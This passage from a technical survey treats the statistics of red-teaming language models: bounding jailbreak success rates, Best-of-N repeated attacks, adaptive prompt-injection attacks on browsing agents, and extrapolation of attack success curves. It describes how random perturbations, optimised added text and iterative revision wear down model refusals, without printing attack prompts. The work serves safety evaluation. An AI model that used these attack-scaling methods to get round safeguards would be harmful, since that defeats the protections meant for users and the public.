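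### Assumptions that would help

A team that knows how probable each attack is under both P and Q can use importance sampling, which reweights the results by multiplying each by Q/P. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, it takes about e^D draws from P to estimate averages under Q accurately, where D is D(Q||P). That is about 150 draws at 5 nats and 485 million at 20. If an attacker always sends the same prompt, and that prompt has probability μ under P, then D is ln(1/μ) and the formula gives 1/μ draws, which is also how many it takes on average to find the prompt.

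These are order-of-magnitude sample sizes for a rough estimate, not the sample sizes needed for a 95% bound. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the result to rare events. One term in its error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so making that term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) constructs quantities that the method estimates with a large error most of the time when there are too few draws.

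Red teams rarely know Q, so they would need some other assumption. One is smoothness, meaning that similar prompts have similar chances of success. Suppose every attack that works at least half the time has a neighbourhood with probability 1 in 1,000 under P, in which attacks work at least a quarter of the time. If any such attack exists, the average success rate under P is at least 1 in 4,000, so 11,982 independent trials from P without a success rule out such an attack at the 95% level. A team can test the smoothness assumption only around jailbreaks it has already found, by varying them. Known jailbreaks provide little support for it, since even the variants of the cipher attack described at the beginning differed widely in how often they worked.

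Another assumption is coverage, meaning that no real attack is more than M times as probable under Q as under P. This gives q ≤ Mp. Logs of real attacks can provide evidence about coverage if the team sorts the attacks into classes, such as techniques. The Good–Turing estimator then estimates the chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen class by dividing the number of classes seen once by the number of logged attacks. If 40 techniques appear once each among 2,000 logged attacks, the estimated chance that the next attack uses a technique not in the log is 2%.

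Suppose the red team tested every technique in that log, with M = 10 and a bound on p of 0.1%. The covered attacks then add at most 1 percentage point to q and the unseen techniques add about 2, so q is at most about 3%. The ratio must also hold for individual attacks, since two attacks can use the same technique but differ greatly in skill. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimator to classes that a tester has seen, but fewer than a chosen number of times.

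The log must contain real attacks. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that the same formula estimates how many users will meet a new bug when it is applied to user reports, but only what an automated testing tool will find next when it is applied to that tool's results.

They call the estimate an upper bound because it is too high on average, but it is not a confidence bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it fell below the true value in 47% of samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds with a chosen probability. With 3,000 observations, its 95% margin of error is 9.3 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 26 million observations. Li and colleagues' method gave tighter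 bounds than a Good–Turing baseline on records of real coding sessions with AI agents. They also extend it to tests whose tasks follow a different distribution from real use, as long as the tester knows how the two distributions differ.

Logs cannot confirm a limit on the relative entropy D(Q||P), which a team might assume instead. Even if 3,000 independently logged attacks all fall inside the red team's pool, up to 1 in 1,000 real attacks may still lie outside it. Any attack that is possible under Q but impossible under P makes D(Q||P) infinite, although attacks that rare can raise q by only 0.1 percentage points. It is therefore safer to assume that the pool covers all but a small share of attacks. Under either assumption, old logs may not describe attackers who have since learned something new.

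### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a limit on attackers that would require no knowledge of Q. The attacker wants to learn a hidden property T of the model by sending queries. Each answer provides at most I bits of mutual information about T, which is the average reduction in uncertainty from seeing it. Their theorem states that, to determine T with an error probability of at most ε, any attacker needs at least

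log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, even if each query depends on the earlier answers. A developer could then work out how many queries to allow each user from the amount of information in an answer.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4. The attackers tried to jailbreak the models, extract hidden instructions and recover text that the models had been made to forget. They saw the model's answer, either alone or with token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both. The researchers used neural networks to estimate I for each case. They counted queries until success, up to a cap of 2,000, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the query count against the logarithm of I. The formula predicts a slope of −1.

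| Type of attack | Fitted slopes across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Adaptive (two algorithms that use the model's feedback) | −1.03 to −0.97 |
| Non-adaptive (repeated paraphrasing) | −0.32 to 0.26 |

Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. The paper describes all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, although its table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The cap on queries may have flattened the slopes for paraphrasing, because a run that would have taken 20,000 queries counts the same as one that would have taken 2,100.

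A slope of −1 shows that the query count is inversely proportional to I, but it doesn't test the factor log₂(1/ε), and the theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose T is a fair coin flip and the model answers every query with the true value of T. Each answer carries one bit, so for ε = 1% the theorem requires at least 6.64 queries, but a single query is enough to determine T with no error.

The mistake lies in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, which connects the chance of a wrong guess with the remaining uncertainty. For a property with two values, N queries must satisfy

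N × I ≥ H(T) − h(ε),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before the attack and h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε, both in bits. The proof correctly notes that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε). It then concludes that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). But h(ε) enters the inequality with a minus sign, so replacing it with something larger only weakens the bound. For the coin flip, the substitution gives N × I ≥ 1 − 6.64, which every N satisfies. Without it, Fano's inequality gives N × I ≥ 0.92, or at least one query, which is correct.

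For a property with K possible values, such as the text of a hidden instruction, the paper also derives N × I ≥ (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1. This standard form of the inequality is correct. The lower bound depends mainly on how many texts are possible and hardly at all on ε.

A factor of log(1/ε) does appear when answers are noisy, but it is divided by relative entropy instead of mutual information. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the expected number of queries is at least about ln(1/ε) divided by the relative entropy between the answers under the two hypotheses. If each answer about the coin is right 90% of the time, the relative entropy is 1.76 nats, and with both error probabilities at 1% the bound is 2.6 queries on average. The mutual information is only 0.53 bits, so Kaneko and Baldwin's formula requires 13 queries, although a majority vote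 over five answers is wrong only 0.86% of the time.

*Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) gives the number of queries a good strategy needs in two parts. The first part, for finding the likely value, is the initial uncertainty divided by the information per query. The second, for confirming that value, has the form log(1/ε) divided by a relative entropy. If the answers have no noise, the relative entropy is infinite and the second part is zero.

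In these examples the published formula overstates the attacker's work, so a developer who relied on it could set a query limit too high. The experiments also don't measure what the theorem describes, because an attacker who correctly concludes that the model will always refuse has determined T without error but has not jailbroken anything.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have studied adaptive testing for longer than red-teamers have. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. If it has found none, the residual risk is the probability that its next input will reveal one. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species, where each part of the code that an input reaches is a species. A new bug also counts as one, so the residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability, the chance that the next input finds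 a new species. Testers can estimate that chance with the Good–Turing formula, even when no bug has appeared.

The formula assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Blackbox fuzzers, which ignore the program's response, roughly satisfy this. Greybox fuzzers store every input that reaches new code as a seed, and modify these seeds to make later inputs. Each new seed changes the distribution, and the probability of finding a given bug rises during the campaign (Liyanage, 2021, *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*). Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that blackbox estimators substantially understate the risk of a greybox campaign, so an engineer who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early.

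They proposed two corrections. The reset estimator counts only species seen once since a recent seed joined the collection, on the grounds that the distribution has changed little since then. For each seed, the mean-local estimator divides the number of species seen once while the fuzzer was modifying that seed by the number of times the fuzzer chose it. It then averages the results, weighting each seed by its chance of being chosen next.

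Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, also found that one input can reach a thousand new pieces of code at once, a problem that resembles the clustering of red-team trials. In their example, a single run raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate after 100 runs is then 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their version counts the inputs that reach at least one such piece, and gives 0.03.

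They tested all three estimators on eight programs, with 20 greybox campaigns of 24 hours for each.

| Estimator | Typical error in the discovery probability |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean-local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean-local, counting inputs | about 33 times too high |

As Lee and Böhme write it, the reset formula divides a count from the recent window by the number of inputs in the whole campaign, which by itself would lower the estimate. Liyanage reports that the mean-local estimator almost never understated the discovery probability, so its errors are at least on the safe side. But the discovery probability is far above the residual risk. In a separate test without feedback on four programs with known bugs, the estimate that counts inputs was roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the actual chance of a new bug.

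Adaptive bias may also fade as a campaign runs out of new code to find. Liyanage derives this using relative entropy, under assumptions about how fuzzers behave. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues define the bias as the difference between the rates at which a greybox and a blackbox fuzzer discover new code, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026). They consider it unsettled whether this difference shrinks steadily, and plan to measure it by running both kinds of fuzzer from the same seeds.

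A red team could adapt the mean-local method by counting, for each template, the kinds of answer that the template had produced only once. The team would first have to define those kinds, since conversations have no agreed equivalent of code coverage. The estimate would bound the risk of a jailbreak only if every jailbreak counted as a new kind of answer. Even then, it would apply only to the same attacker's next attempt. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts the residual-risk estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer efficiency don't exceed the tester's.

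## Experiments on repeated attempts at the same request

The simplest way for an attacker to use more resources than the red team is to repeat the same request more times. Several studies have measured how ASR@N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, grows with N. In most of them, the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, so the growth depends on how much the hidden success rate varies between requests.

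### Measured growth

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent each of 159 requests from the public HarmBench collection to eight models up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once without changes. With random changes, it complied at least once with 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

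The attacks broke 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all requests had the same success rate, the first figure would mean a rate of 0.53% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would break 99.5% of the requests. Progress was slower because the easy requests are broken early, and those that remain are harder on average. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase broke about 39% of the requests that were still unbroken.

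Hughes and colleagues found that the curves roughly follow

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b differ between models. They fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result after 10,000. For text attacks the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final rate.

Much of the growth came from the random changes. After 500 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests on three leading models. Resending the requests unchanged 500 times gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times lower. Repeating one wording is a form of clustering, because all the attempts share whatever makes that wording easy or hard to refuse.

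The judge's accuracy matters more with many attempts than with one, since a single false alarm is enough to mark a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 failed attempts at a request will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to answer 50 unchanged requests 100 times each. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 answers, the keyword search counted 100% of the requests as broken, a trained classifier 80% and a language model 50%. The researchers' informal reading gave about 42%.

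Correcting false alarms afterwards causes a different error. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request at the first flagged answer and later checked the flags by hand. If they rejected a flag, they counted the request as unbroken, although the attack had ended early. They attribute the apparent plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this error.

A large number of attempts can also include few independent ones. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a hundred attempts in one of their experiments were one attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varied. They recommend counting the distinct answers to each request as a check. After they fixed the experiment, a defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts failed at least once on 12 of 100 requests within 100 attempts, while one that stopped 95.6% failed on 10. The average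 over attempts doesn't show how the failures are spread over the requests.

### SABER: extrapolation with a Beta distribution

Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict ASR@N from a much smaller test. They tested all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges on the same 159 requests. One attack changes the text at random, another uses a trained model to add text, and the third uses one to rewrite the request. For each combination, they ran 10,000 independent attempts per request, which gave them an accurate value of ASR@1000. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and repeated the procedure five times.

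SABER assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The chance of k successes in n attempts at a randomly drawn request is then

(n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). SABER multiplies these chances over all requests and picks the α and β that make the product largest. A simpler method would fit the Beta distribution to the observed shares k/n, but that would treat a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if its rate were known to be zero.

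For large N, the Beta model implies that the unbroken share is close to a constant times N^(−α). Dividing its value at N by its value at n removes the constant, which leaves the "anchored" estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack has broken 75% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.37. For 1,000 attempts, the formula multiplies the unbroken 25% by 0.1^0.37, or 0.427. This leaves 10.7% unbroken, so the predicted share of broken requests is 89.3%.

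The predictions missed the measured ASR@1000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. The abstract and the twelve errors in the paper's results both give the 1.66 average, but the introduction to the February 2026 version still gives 1.25. The baseline inserts each request's observed success rate, k/n, into the formula for independent attempts. It therefore treats a request with no successes in the test as unbreakable, and one with even a single success in 100 attempts as almost certain to break within 1,000. As a result, it predicts that the ASR will hardly rise with more attempts than were tested.

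An error of a few percentage points can still be large compared with the share of requests left unbroken. In the worst case, SABER predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and 11.4% did. Feng and colleagues also inverted the formula to predict how many attempts it takes to break 95% of requests. In three examples based on 200 attempts per request, the predictions were between 12% too low and 19% too high.

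The next table gives the fitted parameters for the HarmBench judge. The average rate and the correlation between two attempts at the same request follow from α and β.

| Attack and model | α | β | Average rate | Correlation | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.63 | 75% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 0.28 | 93% |
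| Rewriting, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 0.17 | 99.97% |
| Added text, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Random changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 0.06 | 98% |
| Rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 5.55 | 10% | 0.14 | 99% |

The first two rows show why random changes overtake added text by the fifteenth attempt on GPT-4.1-mini. Added text works on more requests at the first attempt, but its low α means that many of the remaining requests have success rates close to zero. Random changes rarely work on the first attempt, but they have some chance on most requests. In a passage on attack budgets, Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies that it makes risk grow slowly.

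For a fixed total number of attempts, spreading them over many requests usually gives better estimates. In a calculation with 10,000 attempts, α = 0.4 and β = 4, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With real data and about 8,000 attempts, the number of requests made little difference. The average error was 2.15 points with 159 requests and 2.27 with 40.

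The Beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, one of which was marginal, too many requests had rates near 0 or 1. Nine of SABER's twelve predictions of ASR@1000 were too low and two were too high.

### An exponent that drifts

Predictions would be too low if the exponent α rose with the number of attempts instead of staying constant. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that it does rise. The argument starts from trap models in physics, in which a particle has to escape from traps of random depth. In Biroli's version, an attempt has to overcome two barriers, one that depends on the request and one that depends on the random change to its text. The chance of success falls exponentially with their total height.

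Averaged over the random changes, each request has a success rate e^(−E), where E is its effective barrier. In this model E roughly follows a normal distribution across requests. The share of requests unbroken after N attempts is then the average of

exp(−N × e^(−E)).

Requests that fail on all N attempts mostly have a success rate below 1/N. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the share of such requests eventually falls by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. If barriers follow a normal distribution, that factor grows with N. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli fitted a mean barrier of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. Under this fit, 45% of requests have a success rate below 1 in 100, 7.7% below 1 in 1,000 and 0.3% below 1 in 10,000. The share therefore falls by a factor of about 6 in the first step and about 25 in the second.

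Biroli tested this on 400 requests from AdvBench. The main runs added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the model's weights. One run used 100 random changes with 300 answers each, and another used 10,000 changes with one answer each. The local exponent is the percentage by which the unbroken share falls when N rises by 1%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this exponent kept rising under both judges.

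| Attempts | Local exponent, Granite judge | Local exponent, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A Beta distribution is compatible with some rise in the local exponent. The exponent is roughly αN/(N + β), which increases at first but levels off at α once N is much larger than β. In the fits by Feng and colleagues, β never exceeded about 16, and such values would not explain a rise that continues from 300 to 3,000 attempts.

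Biroli also fitted both laws to the run with 100 random changes and predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000. On the same model with the Granite judge, the trap model was typically off by a factor of 1.2 and the Beta model by 1.9. With the HarmBench judge, the factors were about 1.1 and 1.7. This supports the trap model's shape but doesn't show that a small test is enough, because the fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the run it predicted. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. A smaller experiment with random changes to the characters gave the same general form.

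### Two explanations of an exponential regime

In some experiments, the unbroken share begins to fall exponentially. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) compared plain requests with requests to which an algorithm had added text optimised to break the model. Plain requests gave a power law. With the optimised text, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed an additional exponential factor, while a stronger GPT model still followed the power law. The paper reports that short added texts produce power laws and long ones produce exponential growth, with broadly consistent behaviour in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

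Their explanation depends on θ_min, the lowest success rate that any request can have. The unbroken share after N attempts is approximately

C × N^(−ν) × (1 − θ_min)^N.

This is because the average over requests can be written as (1 − θ_min)^N times a second factor. That second factor behaves like N^(−ν) if the share of requests within a small distance ε of the lowest rate is proportional to ε^ν. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, θ_min is zero and only the power law remains. Halder and colleagues suggest that a strong attack makes θ_min positive by raising the success rate of even the safest requests. They support this with a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards unsafe regions.

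Biroli attributes the exponential regime to the dataset being finite, which means it always contains a hardest request. After enough attempts N to break nearly all the others, that request accounts for most of the unbroken share, which then falls exponentially at that request's rate. This happens even if the wider population contains requests with rates arbitrarily close to zero.

The two accounts predict different results as the collection of requests grows. If the wider population has a positive θ_min, the exponential regime should settle at a fixed rate. If the regime instead comes from the hardest request in the sample, it should start later and fall more slowly. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the regime did start later in larger subsets. But these attacks used random noise, which is closer to the weak attacks for which Halder and colleagues expect a power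 law anyway. Repeating the test with optimised text would address the disagreement directly.

Such a test needs requests that differ widely in difficulty. With Biroli's fitted values for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose barriers vary little, increasing the collection from 400 to 40,000 requests would move the start of the exponential regime only from about 110 attempts to about 210. For the 7B model, the start would move from about 15,000 attempts to about 120,000.

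Judge errors are a third possible explanation. If a judge flags some fraction of harmless answers, every request has at least that measured success rate, so θ_min is positive even if the model never complies. Biroli read 500 answers from the 3B model without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli found harm in 2 of 97 answers that only Granite had flagged. The exponential regime measured with Granite, which began after about 111 attempts, therefore consists largely of false alarms. To separate a real minimum rate from this effect, people would have to read the apparent successes on the hardest requests.

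### Requests that never break

The Beta distribution and the trap model both give zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so they imply that an attacker with enough attempts eventually breaks every request. But a given attack may never break some requests, for example because a filter blocks the topic whatever the wording. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests has a success rate of zero and the rates for the rest follow a Beta distribution. ASR@N then approaches 1 − π instead of 100% as N grows.

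The next table describes an attack that has left 25% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts, with α equal to 0.4 among the breakable requests. The middle column is calculated assuming that every request is breakable, and the last column assuming that 10% of all requests are unbreakable.

| Attempts | Unbroken if all are breakable | Unbroken if 10% are unbreakable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
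| 1,000 | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 12.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 10.4% |

A developer who used the middle column would overstate the risk at 10,000 attempts by more than 8 percentage points. In practice, unbreakable requests would also lower the fitted α. This would reduce the error at attempt counts just beyond those tested, but the predicted success rate would still approach 100% as attempts increase.

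Ten thousand failures at one request bound its success rate at 0.03% but do not prove that it is unbreakable. The number of unbroken requests depends on the judge. In Biroli's run of 10,000 attempts per request on the 3B model, the Granite judge flagged at least 90 answers to every request. When success required both judges to agree, 39 of the 400 requests had no successes.

SABER tends to predict too little success. Unbreakable requests would have the opposite effect, which suggests that they were not its main source of error up to 1,000 attempts. But false alarms could hide unbreakable requests, because a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 answers will count 63% of such requests as broken within 1,000 attempts.

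### Dependence between requests, and attackers who learn

The correlations (ρ) in SABER's fits imply that these long runs add little to an estimate for a wider population of requests. With 10,000 attempts at each request, the effective number of trials per request is almost at its limit of 1/ρ. For estimating the average success rate of added text on GPT-4.1-mini, the 1.59 million attempts are equivalent to about 250 independent trials. For random changes on Llama-3.1-8B, they are equivalent to about 2,600.

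Even these figures assume that the requests are independent draws, but requests on related topics may succeed or fail for the same reason. Biroli compared 200 HarmBench requests in six subject categories. Differences between categories accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the effective barrier under the Granite judge, but were not statistically significant under the stricter labels. Most of the analysis treats requests as exchangeable, so it provides little evidence about how many separate topics a red team needs. Predicting results for new requests also tests the fitted distribution.

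The curves also assume that an attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier answers, and Biroli explicitly excludes iterative attacks. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that revises its prompt after each answer. It succeeded on 64% of requests with five parallel searches of up to five rounds, but on 16% with a single search. Cutting the number of searches also removed starting points, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the number of attempts alone. The success rate of an attack that repeats a fixed prompt rose from 32% with one answer to 66% with five.

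*BrowseSafe++* (2026) lets us roughly separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. It tests attacks that hide instructions in the web pages AI agents read. The researchers ran 1,024 tasks against seven agents. They tried the original attack once, then revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. If the original attack has an average success rate of p, 64 independent repetitions of it could succeed on at most 1 − (1 − p)^64 of the tasks, because differences between tasks can only lower that figure.

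| Agent's model | Original attack, one attempt | Most that 64 repeats could reach | Measured with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

For the last three models in the table, adaptation must have raised the chance of success, and the gaps are too large to be explained by chance variation in the few initial successes. The other three agents exceeded the limit by 1 to 10 percentage points. Repetition alone could explain the result for Sonnet 5. The attack was four times as successful against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5 on the first attempt, but less than half as successful after adaptation.

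## Experiments that predict rates too small to observe

Predictions of ASR@N start from attacks that sometimes succeed. If every attempt fails, only the zero-success bound remains, and bounding the rate at 1 in a million takes about three million independent trials. Several groups have tried to get further by estimating the probability that the model would comply with each request. A model that refuses might have complied once in a hundred times or once in a billion, so the estimate adds information even when an attack fails. A team can then extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in its test to a larger population, or sample more often where compliance is common and correct for the oversampling.

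Each method replaces trials with an assumption:

| Method | Assumption that replaces trials |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate from the most dangerous queries tested | The tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the test |
| Sample answers from an unsafe version of the model | The unsafe version often produces every important kind of harmful answer |
| Reach a rare failure through a cascade of easier events | A score places all the failures near the top |
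| Predict the time to the first unsafe answer | New prompts resemble those used for calibration |
| Explore the model's most probable answers | The unexplored answers have little total probability |

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a chosen behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries is usually near Q(100,000), and a test of 1,000 queries is too small to observe it.

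To forecast it, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, allows three shapes for the tail of such a score. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which

ln Pr(score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is large, with a negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, set the left-hand side to ln(1/n) and solve for ψ. It follows that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

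In the next table, the first two rows stand for invented measurements from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts.

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A team that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no jailbreak, yet it could forecast that one query in 100,000 has a success rate of at least 1 in 850 attempts. The forecast magnifies measurement errors. If the second value were 12.5 instead of 12, the forecast success rate would fall to 1 in 2,060.

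Sampling can't measure probabilities this small, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores other wordings of the same information. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

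The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. The forecasts come without an error probability, so a developer can't treat them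 as upper confidence bounds. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real jailbreaks. For each of 10,000 queries, the researchers sampled 100 answers, or 500 if successes were scarce, and counted those containing a keyword from the harmful instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. But 100 answers can hardly distinguish an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero, so this experiment tested the method on much higher probabilities. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

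The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues used it to choose between many queries from a cheap attacking model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

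All of these experiments used attackers who don't adapt, and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. The deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Importance sampling can replace the probability of one fixed sentence with the probability of any harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first make the target model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes it comply more often. They then sample k answers from this steered version and estimate the original model's rate as

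(1/k) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and steered versions. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of answer x.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and a team wants to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. Direct sampling takes about a million answers. If the steered version answers harmfully half the time, and its harmful answers occur in the same proportions as the original model's, each harmful answer has a weight of 1 in 5,000 and the team needs 100 answers.

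Suppose nine tenths of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the steered version produces once in a billion answers. A test with 100 answers will almost certainly miss that kind and put the rate near 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The calculated standard error will still be about 10%, so nothing in the results will reveal the mistake. The method remains unbiased only because one test in ten million would include such an answer, whose weight of 90,000 would raise the estimated probability to 900.

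For the estimate to be unbiased, Angell and colleagues require that the steered version be able to produce every answer the original can. They ensure this by mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the steered version's. The example meets this requirement but still fails, because the steered version produces one kind of answer too rarely for it to appear in the sample. Drawing half of the complete answers from the original model would limit every weight to 2. However, a 95% chance of seeing the missing kind would then take about 66,600 answers, which removes most of the reduction in sample size.

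The researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreak techniques, and compared importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 answers with direct counts from 10,000. Importance sampling generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for the same accuracy, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison left out requests for which the direct count was zero, so it provides little evidence about much lower rates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and a judge's errors affect it as they affect ordinary sampling.

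Rewording a request often changed its estimated rate by several orders of magnitude, even though the rewrites weren't meant to get around the safety rules. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 rewrites. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the same request as users phrase it.

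Angell and colleagues used these estimates to run the closest thing to a later test of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. They split 7,725 rewritten queries at random and used 30% to predict how often the worst query in the other 70% would exceed a given probability of harm. The predictions matched the results well, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The queries also came from 309 requests, each rewritten 25 times. If the researchers assigned each query separately, nearly every request in the second group also had a rewrite in the first, so the test shows little about new requests.

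*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the Gumbel method to scores that measure how close an agent comes to failing a task, and fine-tunes models to make their tail risk easier to forecast. Successful forecasts for these fine-tuned models would not show that the method works for models trained in the usual way.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

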